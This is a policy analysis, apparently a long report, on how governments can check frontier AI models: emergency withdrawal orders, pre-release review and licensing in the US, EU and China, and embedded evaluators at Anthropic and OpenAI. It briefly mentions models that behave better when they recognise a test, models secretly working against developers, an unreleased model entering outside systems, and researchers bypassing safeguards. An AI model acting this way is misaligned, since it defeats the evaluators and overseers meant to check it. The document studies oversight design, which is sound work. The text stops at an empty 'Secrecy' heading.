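Suppose that withdrawing a model costs its developer and customers $15 million a day, or $450 million over 30 days. If the regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that the model is dangerous, an order to withdraw it has to prevent at least $675 million of harm. At 10%, it has to prevent about $4 billion. Weak evidence can therefore justify withdrawing a model that might help someone attack a power grid, but not one that sometimes gives bad financial advice.

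The WhatsApp order did less damage by comparison, because Meta lost little more than fees and some advantage for its own assistant. Regulators can lower C by choosing a narrower order, such as one that makes a developer block one type of request or limit a new model to customers whose identity it has checked. The order against Anthropic was formally limited to foreign nationals, but officials had apparently not found out whether the company could apply it only to them.

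A wrongful order is also hard to reverse in time. Appealing a Commission decision does not automatically suspend it, so the company has to ask the court for a suspension. A&L Goodbody's *EU General Courts refuse interim measures to suspend DSA obligations* lists what the company must show: an arguable case, an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to itself, and a balance of interests in its favour. The EU courts usually treat lost revenue as reparable, so a developer would struggle to show irreparable harm. Without a suspension, it would probably have retired the model before the court ruled on the appeal. Amazon won a suspension of one of its duties under the Digital Services Act in September 2023, but a higher court overturned that suspension.

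Courts sometimes suspend interim orders. In 2001 the European Commission issued one against IMS Health, a company that sold data on medicine sales. The court suspended it within a few months because it had serious doubts about the Commission's legal reasoning and did not consider the harm irreparable. The Commission later withdrew the order (Steptoe). The Commission did not impose another interim order in a competition case until 2019, when it acted against the chipmaker Broadcom. A mistaken order can also discourage a regulator from acting in later cases when an order would be justified.

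Developers have less protection under US export controls. The statute exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the usual rules on judicial review, and Anthropic got its models back by negotiating privately.

Without published evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the June order was a security decision or political pressure on a company that had quarrelled with the government. In March 2026, three months before the shutdown, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. This does not prove that the order was a reprisal. The Commerce Department had an agreement to test Anthropic's models at the same time, and the Atlantic Council describes the government's conduct as inconsistent.

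Developers may also disclose less if reporting a weakness can lead to a shutdown the same day. The Atlantic Council suggests that thresholds for government review should not depend on what companies volunteer. That would protect honest companies, though officials may have no other way to learn of some dangers. Compulsory reporting would help more, because a developer that kept quiet would then risk a penalty too. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but that may not include cases where a researcher bypasses a safeguard without causing harm.

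### Limits on emergency orders

The Atlantic Council proposes that the US government publish its criteria for restricting a model that is already on the market. The criteria would list the capabilities that lead to a review, distinguish faults the developer can patch from national emergencies, and state how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Before acting, the government would have to put its finding of broad and continuing harm in writing. It would send the finding to Congress within 48 hours. An order restricting a model would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

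The written finding is probably the most valuable of these safeguards, because a court could review it and other developers could learn from it which weaknesses to fix in their own models. The Commission explained its WhatsApp order in a press release the day it issued the order, but published the full decision only four months later.

The 30-day limit would not have shortened the shutdown of Fable 5, which lasted 19 days. Thirty days is also more than a third of the time that Fable 5 was the newest model in its line. When a US court issues an emergency order without hearing the other side, it normally expires after 14 days, and that limit would suit frontier models better. The three-year limit on the WhatsApp order would be far too long for an order against a single model.

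Under the proposal, the Commerce Department could restrict a model only after a written finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests frontier models. People who know how to evaluate a model would therefore make the technical judgement. But the Atlantic Council concedes that the centre is underfunded and has no confirmed director, and in an emergency the government might not be able to wait for its finding.

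### Do early orders deter?

An interim order can make a breach less attractive by shortening the time a developer profits from it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a developer gains $100 million by skipping a test and releasing a model five weeks early. If there is an even chance that a regulator will take the model off the market after one week, the expected gain falls to $60 million. The fine needed to deter the developer then falls from $666 million to about $400 million, assuming a 20% chance of paying it three years later and a discount rate of 10%.

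But an order that only returns a company to lawful conduct lets it keep whatever it gained beforehand. Meta did not have to give up any users that its assistant won while its rivals were shut out. The shutdown of Fable 5 cost the developer all sales of the model for 19 days, which was more than any gain from a particular shortcut. But the shutdown could deter other developers only if they knew what to avoid, and the government did not publish a standard.

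Early action against one company seems so far to have had a limited effect on others. Meta's pause in training in June 2024 was widely reported, and the same Irish authority was responsible for X, but X kept training Grok on Europeans' posts until the authority prepared to go to court. The threat of an order seems to work better on the company that receives it. Meta readmitted its rivals in March after such a threat, although it conceded as little as it could.

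Threats may become more credible if regulators carry them out more often. The Commission has issued only two interim orders in competition cases since the current rules took effect in 2004, but Ribera promised to use the power again in similar circumstances.

An interim order can also deter a company from continuing a breach, because it sets a duty that is easier to check than the disputed one. Lawyers may argue for years about whether Meta abused a dominant position, but anyone can check whether a rival's assistant works on WhatsApp. A company that disobeys the order is very likely to be caught, and the regulator can fine it without first settling the main case. The AI Office will have this advantage only if the courts accept that it can fine a developer for ignoring an interim measure.

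## Would review before release work at this pace?

An interim order usually comes only after people have started using a model. In a pre-deployment review, a government or independent body examines the model before release, and the developer may have to wait for the result. A well-staffed regulator could probably manage a 30-day review of every flagship model. A 90-day review would often still be running when the developer had its next model ready, so it makes sense only for the largest advances.

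### The American framework

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Under the order, officials first develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.

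If it does, the developer can let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says the developer and the government choose these partners together. The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, so everyone else may wait longer. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* reports that officials had earlier considered a 90-day review.

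Developers are not formally required to take part, and the order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

Even so, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, and gives the reasons in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together they let the government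 decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it.

Critics on the right agree. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as an involuntary preapproval system presented as a voluntary testing programme. That seems a fair description of its effects. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

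The system lacks some useful features of a real licence. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but has not published it, so developers can't know which test results would delay a model or how to design one to meet the standard. There is also no published route of appeal. OpenAI cooperated over GPT-5.6 but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

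The partners-only stage for GPT-5.6 lasted about 12 days, or a fifth of the time between Anthropic's Opus releases. Officials had seen the model's capabilities before that stage began, so the whole review took longer.

### Notice without a wait in the EU

EU law gives officials information early but doesn't make developers wait for a response before releasing a model. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10^25 computing operations in training, or after the developer learns that it will. The Act presumes that a model trained with this much computation poses a systemic risk. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice may arrive before the model exists.

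Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice also promise to send the AI Office a report on each such model by the time they release it. The report covers the developer's tests and safeguards and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 working days late, as long as it sends an interim version on time. Those three weeks are more than a third of the time an Opus model is the newest in its line.

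The early notice may be more useful than the report. A large training run can last months, and the AI Office could use that time to prepare its own tests and question the developer without delaying the release. But if the finished model looked dangerous, the Office would have to either persuade the developer to hold it back or order an interim measure, and the developer could challenge its power to issue that order in court.

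### Registration in China

Since August 2023, China has required developers to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. A developer assesses its own service and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, along with details of its training data, its list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office examines the service and passes the file to the national regulator, which makes the final decision. The process usually takes months.

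The tests are mostly about content, so a model that is very good at cyberattacks could still pass. A 2024 technical document, which later became the basis for a national standard, called for at least 10,000 blocked keywords and 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers had to be acceptable. The list of unacceptable content begins with threats to the political system and also includes discrimination and invasion of privacy.

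By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services. Chinese developers have still released models quickly, partly because the register covers services, so a developer can apparently improve the model behind a registered service without repeating the whole process each time. A business that builds on a registered model goes through a simpler local procedure. The rules also don't apply to models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public.

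China's experience shows that prior approval and frequent releases can coexist, but it provides little evidence about whether a review can find dangerous abilities. American opponents of licensing also fear China's example. According to a James Madison Institute commentary, if developers need government approval to earn revenue, the government can extract concessions from them, which could eventually include limits on free speech.

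### The MONITOR Act and Amodei's proposal

In early December 2026, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would make approval before release a legal requirement in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing system that would formalise what the administration already does. Independent verification organisations would test advanced models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers and lets the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Congress has not passed either bill.

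Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes controls that begin earlier. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a general pause but calls for developers to slow down. As Parekh explains in *AI* (2026), developers at or near the frontier would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government or licensed testers would examine the models and could block training as well as release.

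Amodei also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The wait would limit research, so customers could use the model in the meantime. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

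Suppose a developer finishes a much stronger model every 60 days. Without a wait, the newest model its researchers can use is 30 days old on average. A wait adds its full length to that age, so the average would be 44 days under Anthropic's 14-day rule and 120 days under a 90-day rule. Under the 90-day rule, the developer would always have finished at least one stronger model than the one its researchers were using. Progress would probably slow by less than these numbers suggest, because an older model can still do much of the work. The wait would also give outside evaluators time to study a model before its successor depended on it.

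| Scheme | Status | Can officials block a release? | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | In force, voluntary | Not under the order itself | Up to 30 days before release to partners |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force | Only through a separate measure | None |
| Chinese registration | In force | Yes | Usually months |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Yes | Until approval |
| Amodei's proposal | Proposal | Yes | 60 to 90 days before use in research |

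### How many reviews at once

If a new model comes out every 60 days, close to the Opus average of 57, a 30-day review takes up half the time between releases. The last 30 days of a 90-day review overlap with the review of the next model.

Review before release doesn't have to reduce the number of releases. If the regulator can review several models at once, a developer still releases about six models a year, each 30 or 90 days later than it otherwise would. But if the regulator could review only one of a developer's models at a time, and each review took 90 days, it would finish four reviews a year while the developer submitted six. Each model would wait 30 days longer than the one before, so the seventh would wait six months before its review began.

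The average number of reviews under way is

number of developers × length of review / interval between releases.

If five developers each released a new model every 60 days, they would submit about 30 models a year in total. The table shows the average number under review at any time, first if the regulator reviews every model and then if it reviews one in three.

| Length of review | Share of the 60-day interval | Every model | One model in three |
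|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 23% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 30 days | 50% | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 60 days | 100% | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 90 days | 150% | 7.5 | 2.5 |

If each review needed a team of 15, 30-day reviews would occupy about 38 people on average and 90-day reviews about 113. The AI Office's safety team had 38 staff in July 2026, enough for the average load of 30-day reviews if it did nothing else.

But releases don't arrive evenly. If the five developers release at unrelated times, each has a 50% chance of having a model under a 30-day review on any given day. The chance that at least four do is 19%, so a regulator with three teams would have too few on almost one day in five. Rivals also tend to release models in response to each other, which would make the peaks higher.

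Lawmakers must decide what happens when the regulator is late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body. Under the proposal, the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be effective only if the centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Without a deadline, understaffing would delay the developer's release, and the government would have less reason to hire. As a compromise, lawmakers could let the regulator extend the deadline once, for a limited time, if it gave written reasons.

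### Reviewing only large advances

A 90-day review of one model in three would need no more staff than a 30-day review of every model. Since a catastrophe is most likely to come from a new ability, reviewing fewer models for longer seems the better use of the same staff.

Someone still has to decide which models are large advances, and developers have a reason to describe theirs as small ones. Suppose a law requires review when a model scores at least 10 points more on a set of tests than the model before it. A developer whose models each gained four points would never need a review, even though the third would score 12 points more than the model it started with. The law should instead compare each model with the last one that went through a full review.

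Computing power would be a simpler test. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later substantial modifications. A developer therefore can't stay below the limit by splitting up the training. But once a model has passed the limit, every later version is above it too, so the limit can't be used to distinguish a major advance from a minor update. It also misses gains from better methods that need no extra computing power.

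A short screening test for every model would reduce the work by identifying which ones need a full review. If screening took one team three days per model and a full review took 30, screening 30 models a year and fully reviewing 10 of them would take about 390 days of a team's work, compared with 900 for fully reviewing all 30. The classified American tests may work roughly like this, since they determine which models the framework covers.

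A review triggered by a model's capability would still miss some harms. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users was not a large advance in capability, and a chatbot can digitally undress a stranger in a photograph without being the most capable on the market. For faults like these, regulators would have to rely on ordinary testing duties, lawsuits and penalties.

### Approving changes in advance

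The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical devices that use AI. A company normally has to apply again when it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For the most common type of application, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time it spends waiting for the company to respond. A company that retrained its software every few months could spend much of the year applying.

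In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a predetermined change control plan, a list of future changes that a company can make without applying again. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the agency asks the company to describe each change and assess its benefits and risks. The company must also explain how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update.

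Suppose a company makes software that hospitals use to look for signs of a stroke on brain scans. The plan might let the company retrain it on images from new types of scanner, provided that it still detects at least 95% of strokes and raises false alarms for no more than 10% of healthy patients. If the company wants the software to find tumours as well, it has to apply again, because that is a new medical purpose.

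Congress also guarded against gradual drift. Many companies win clearance by showing that a new device is about as safe and effective as an existing one. They must compare it with the version of the existing device that the FDA reviewed, not one the manufacturer later changed under a plan.

A frontier developer could agree on similar limits with a regulator. For example, it might commit to keeping later versions below a fixed score on tests of cyberattack and biological weapons skills, and to ensuring that they refuse at least 99% of a set of dangerous requests. A version within these limits could go on sale immediately, while the developer sent the test results to the regulator. If two in three releases qualified, the number of full reviews for five developers would fall from 30 a year to 10. The regulator could repeat the tests on a quarter of the other 20, adding only five short checks.

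Such a plan would work well for changes to a model's filters, smaller and cheaper versions, and updates that make a model faster. The EU's code already takes a similar approach, letting developers skip some steps, including outside evaluation, for a model at least as safe as one that has been through the full process.

The FDA's approach would suit new flagship models much less well. The agency judges a device for a stated medical purpose, while people use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks. A developer also can't list in advance abilities it doesn't expect a model to have. Tests become outdated quickly, since one that is hard for this year's models may be so easy for next year's that their scores barely differ. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user.

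The limits would therefore need frequent revision. To change a rule, US agencies usually have to publish a draft and consider comments, which often takes more than a year. Limits agreed with each developer would be easier to update than limits in a regulation, but the regulator should publish them so that the public and rivals could see whether it treated every developer alike.

An agreed plan would also make it easier to impose penalties after a version is retired, because the regulator could show from records that the version had exceeded its limits or that the developer hadn't run the tests.

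### Harms that appear only in use

Reviewers will miss faults that are rare or that develop slowly. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. Reviewers who ran 100,000 conversations would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it, but if the public had 100 million conversations a day, the model would give such an answer about 100 times on the first day. The lawsuits over GPT-4o concern long relationships between a chatbot and a vulnerable person, which reviewers would also struggle to reproduce.

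Reviewers would easily find other faults. Anyone who had asked Grok's image tools for a picture of a real person without clothes would have discovered the problem in minutes. Researchers reportedly got past Fable 5's safeguards soon after its release, so a month of attacks by skilled outsiders beforehand might have exposed the same weakness. Releasing a model to a limited group first, as the American order envisages, gives developers some evidence from real use before millions of people have access.

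Because tests miss things, approval should not protect a developer from later claims. Amodei argues that complying with AI regulation should not shield companies from liability, and that liability alone would not ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. But a developer would then pay for the review without gaining legal certainty. Courts could reduce that problem by treating a thorough and honest review as evidence of care, which the injured person could still rebut.

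### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that applies only to release does not cover a model that the developer uses internally without releasing it. One of the Anthropic models that entered outside organisations' systems during tests was unreleased. In a September 2026 letter, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the US Senate to require more examination of models before both internal and external use (ARI, 2026).

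A long review before release could even make this problem worse. During a 90-day review, a developer could use the new model to write code and design its successor while the public and its competitors had only the old one. The developer would get much of the new model's benefit without having shown that it was safe. Amodei's waiting period addresses this directly. So would the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, under which officials would test models before internal use as well as before release.

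Extending review to internal models would greatly increase the work, because developers train many versions that they never sell. If each flagship had two unreleased versions that needed a review, the 30 reviews a year for five developers would become 90. A regulator could instead focus on when a developer first gives a much stronger model access to the internet or to the developer's own research. A rule covering internal models would also be harder to enforce, because employees may be the only people who know that a developer has started using one.

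### Who gains from licensing

AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* favors industry standards that develop from experience, and warns that government licensing could shield established companies from competition. If a review cost $5 million, that would be 0.01% of yearly revenue for a developer with $50 billion and 5% for one with $100 million.

Limiting reviews to frontier models answers much of this objection, since a company that can afford to train with more than 10^26 operations can usually afford a review. A small developer would not need one until it came close to the leaders. The threshold would still need to be revised regularly, because as computing power becomes cheaper, more companies would pass a fixed threshold each year.

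Favouritism is harder to prevent. Conner points out that under a secret framework the president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or give one political party early access and refuse the other. The partners who receive a model first also gain an advantage over their rivals. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would limit this abuse. The MONITOR Act could in principle provide a clearer legal basis than the current system, but an independent tester that developers choose and pay might be too lenient in order to keep their business.

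### What the delay costs

A 30-day review could also delay access to new capabilities for businesses that use AI, as Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Suppose a new flagship model is worth $10 million a day more than its predecessor to the developer and its customers combined. A 30-day delay then costs them $300 million. If the worst plausible outcome is a disaster costing $100 billion, the review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that disaster by at least 0.3 percentage points. If the worst outcome would cost only $1 billion, the review has to lower the chance by at least 30 points, which few reviews could do. This is another reason to review the largest advances and let minor updates through.

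RANE warns that American limits on releases could help Chinese developers. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A 30-day review would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead, and a 90-day review between a quarter and a half. But developers would lose this time only once, when reviews begin, rather than again with each model, as long as the regulator keeps up. The loss would also affect only the models on the market, because developers can continue their research during a review.

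A legally required delay would leave the order of the race between American developers mostly unchanged, because it would apply to all of them. A developer that waits alone takes a larger risk of falling behind. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improve. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

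For models that are good at finding security flaws, some delay is useful in itself. If trusted partners such as banks, power companies and software makers get the model a few weeks early, they can use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

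## Can ongoing supervision keep pace with new models?

A review before release has to start again with each model. In ongoing supervision, officials or evaluators with standing access oversee a company continuously, whether or not anyone suspects a breach. They look mainly at how the company works, including who can delay a release and how staff monitor the models they use internally. These practices usually outlast any one model, so a supervisor who learned about them in March can still use that knowledge in September. An investigator usually has to open a case and request documents to learn the same things.

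Supervision can therefore keep pace with new models better than investigations can. But most outside evaluators now working inside AI companies are there by invitation, and none of them can stop a release.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

US law requires regulators to examine most banks every 12 or 18 months, and teams of examiners work at the largest banks all year. Examiners can read loan files, internal risk reports and the minutes of board meetings. Banks pay for much of this supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets almost all its money from the fees it charges them.

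Examiners usually begin by giving the bank a confidential rating and list of problems to correct. If the bank does not correct them, the regulator can issue a formal order, fine the bank, remove its executives or limit its growth. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its controls, and lifted the limit only in 2025.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at US power plants since the late 1970s, traditionally at least two at each site. Its rules have long required plants to give inspectors office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Fees from the industry cover nearly all of the NRC's budget, but the NRC employs the inspectors, chooses what they examine and limits how long they stay at one plant. It publishes most of their reports,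 whereas bank examination reports are secret. Only the NRC itself can order a reactor to shut down.

### Does supervision change what companies do?

The best evidence comes from 1983, when the office that supervised savings and loan institutions in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff moved with it, and examinations fell by about a third. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compares these institutions with others elsewhere, which is possible because their conduct had not caused the move. Those with less supervision grew faster and made riskier investments, although the rules had not changed. They also failed more often, but this is harder to attribute to reduced supervision because oil prices collapsed in 1986 and damaged the region's economy.

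More attention from supervisors also seems to help at large banks. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spent their time. The largest banks in each district received more attention than banks of similar size that ranked lower in their own districts. These banks had less risky loans and coped better with downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less. The two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, though a bank's rank depends largely on which other banks happen to be in its district.

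Rezende and Wu (2014) used a rule that made examinations more frequent once a bank's assets passed a cutoff. Banks just above the cutoff had fewer bad loans and higher profits than those just below.

These studies found real but mostly modest effects, as did the research on workplace inspections. Comparable evidence for nuclear plants is scarce, partly because every plant has inspectors, so researchers have no uninspected plants to compare them with. Bank examiners have known for decades how to recognise a bad loan, but nobody has an equally reliable test for whether an AI model will work against its developer.

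### Warnings that came to nothing

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors saw many of its problems but did not prevent its failure in March 2023. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Its assets had roughly tripled in two years, and supervisors were slow to recognise how serious its weaknesses had become. They then spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement on how the bank would manage its risks, and the bank failed before they finished. A developer working at the pace of Anthropic's Opus line would release three models in seven months.

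The review partly blamed a policy change that had led supervisors to collect more evidence before acting. The dispute over how readily supervisors should act has returned. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank.

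Supervisors can also be stationed away from the unit where the problem occurs. The New York Times reported that about 110 examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, but none were based in the investment unit that lost more than $6 billion that year.

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, acid ate almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid over several years while Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors worked on site. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection, but the agency let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that only a steel lining about a centimetre thick was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. The company had given the NRC false information about the lid's condition, and it later paid a $5.45 million fine and $28 million to settle a criminal case.

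The supervisors of both the bank and the reactor had the authority to act early but waited. Standing access helps supervisors find problems sooner, but it does not make them more willing to impose a costly order on a company that disagrees.

### The AI Office's dialogues

In the EU, supervision of AI developers began before enforcement. Since August 2025, the AI Office has held talks with developers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks, which the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission expected to continue these talks, and perhaps hold more of them, after it gained the power to impose fines in August 2026.

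Officials can hold the dialogues without suspecting a breach and can continue them from one model to the next. However, they do not work inside the companies, so they depend largely on what developers choose to show them. Before enforcement began, Christoph argued that the AI Office could establish routine supervision by sending information requests to every developer that had signed the Code of Practice. He also warned that if dialogues ended in vague assurances, developers would conclude that the Office wanted to avoid confrontation. The Office sent its August requests to several developers, which is closer to routine supervision than to an investigation of one company.

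### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, received desks, company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what belongs in them.

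According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be accountable for its decisions without publishing details that would help malicious users or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the details and publish their conclusions.

METR had already begun a large assessment at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October, a small team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees held about 15 interviews with staff and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

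METR published the results on 5 November, 85 days after it started. Anthropic had released two flagship models in that time, but the results were still current because they described the company's research as a whole. The European Commission's case against X took more than eight times as long.

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered more companies in less depth. It assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR examined the period from 16 February to 16 March and published the report in May, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.7. Some of the evidence about particular models was therefore already old, but the evidence about the companies' monitoring was probably still useful.

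Evaluators with this kind of access find faults. METR reports that in another project, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. This is evidence that supervision detects problems, but it is too early to know whether supervision makes developers more careful.

### OpenAI's four assessors

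In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo Research will check whether models secretly work against their developers during training, testing and internal use. Its team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

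The nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception, under terms it published in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant any further access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused.

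Transluce itself points out that this is not employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argues that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's Sam Altman promised in September. The restriction on internal models is probably the most serious, because some of the worst recent incidents happened before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in saying so because it hopes to do more of this work, but the dates support its argument.

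### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, which US Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released in outline on 19 November 2026, would make supervision compulsory. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose fines for violations, and create emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

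According to Hashim and colleagues, the discussion draft that followed would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities, much as the Federal Reserve limited Wells Fargo's growth. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, enough time for nine releases at the Opus pace. In the meantime, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

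The table compares these arrangements with supervision of banks and nuclear plants.

| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Publication | Power to stop a release or activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examiners | All records | Officials; banks pay fees | Reports secret, most formal orders public | Regulator can restrict the bank |
| Nuclear resident inspectors | Same as employees | Officials; plants pay fees | Most reports public | NRC can order a shutdown |
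| AI Office dialogues | What developers provide, with formal powers in reserve | Officials | Officials decide, but must protect trade secrets | Commission can request withdrawal |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to the company's risk staff | Nonprofit; takes no payment from Anthropic | METR decides; Anthropic can redact | None |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreed separately for each project | Outside organisations | Assessors publish; OpenAI can seek redactions | None |
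| SAFE AI Act draft | Evaluators inside the company | Officials | Presumably through the regulator | Regulator could block dangerous models |

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A supervisor who works beside a company's staff for years may come to see things their way, or may hope to work there. Economists and lawyers call this capture. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) measured something close to it in *Inconsistent Regulators*. Many American banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare how the two treated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. State officials may have worried more about the local economy or had less expertise, but the bank's rating depended partly on who examined it.

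The risk is greater when a company chooses its own evaluator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private pollution auditors. Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was well above. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others check some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

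METR takes no payment from Anthropic, although it uses free computing from the company. But Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is still too close to Anthropic, citing METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. This conclusion seems too strong, since a friendly evaluator can still find a security hole, as METR did, but the social ties matter more when METR has to decide whether to embarrass the company.

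Anthropic's draft bill would not fix this. It would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Gujarat's auditors did not need a bonus to report what factories wanted, because they hoped to be hired again. A better system would charge all developers a fee and have a public body assign the evaluators and rotate them between companies every few years.

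### Secrecy

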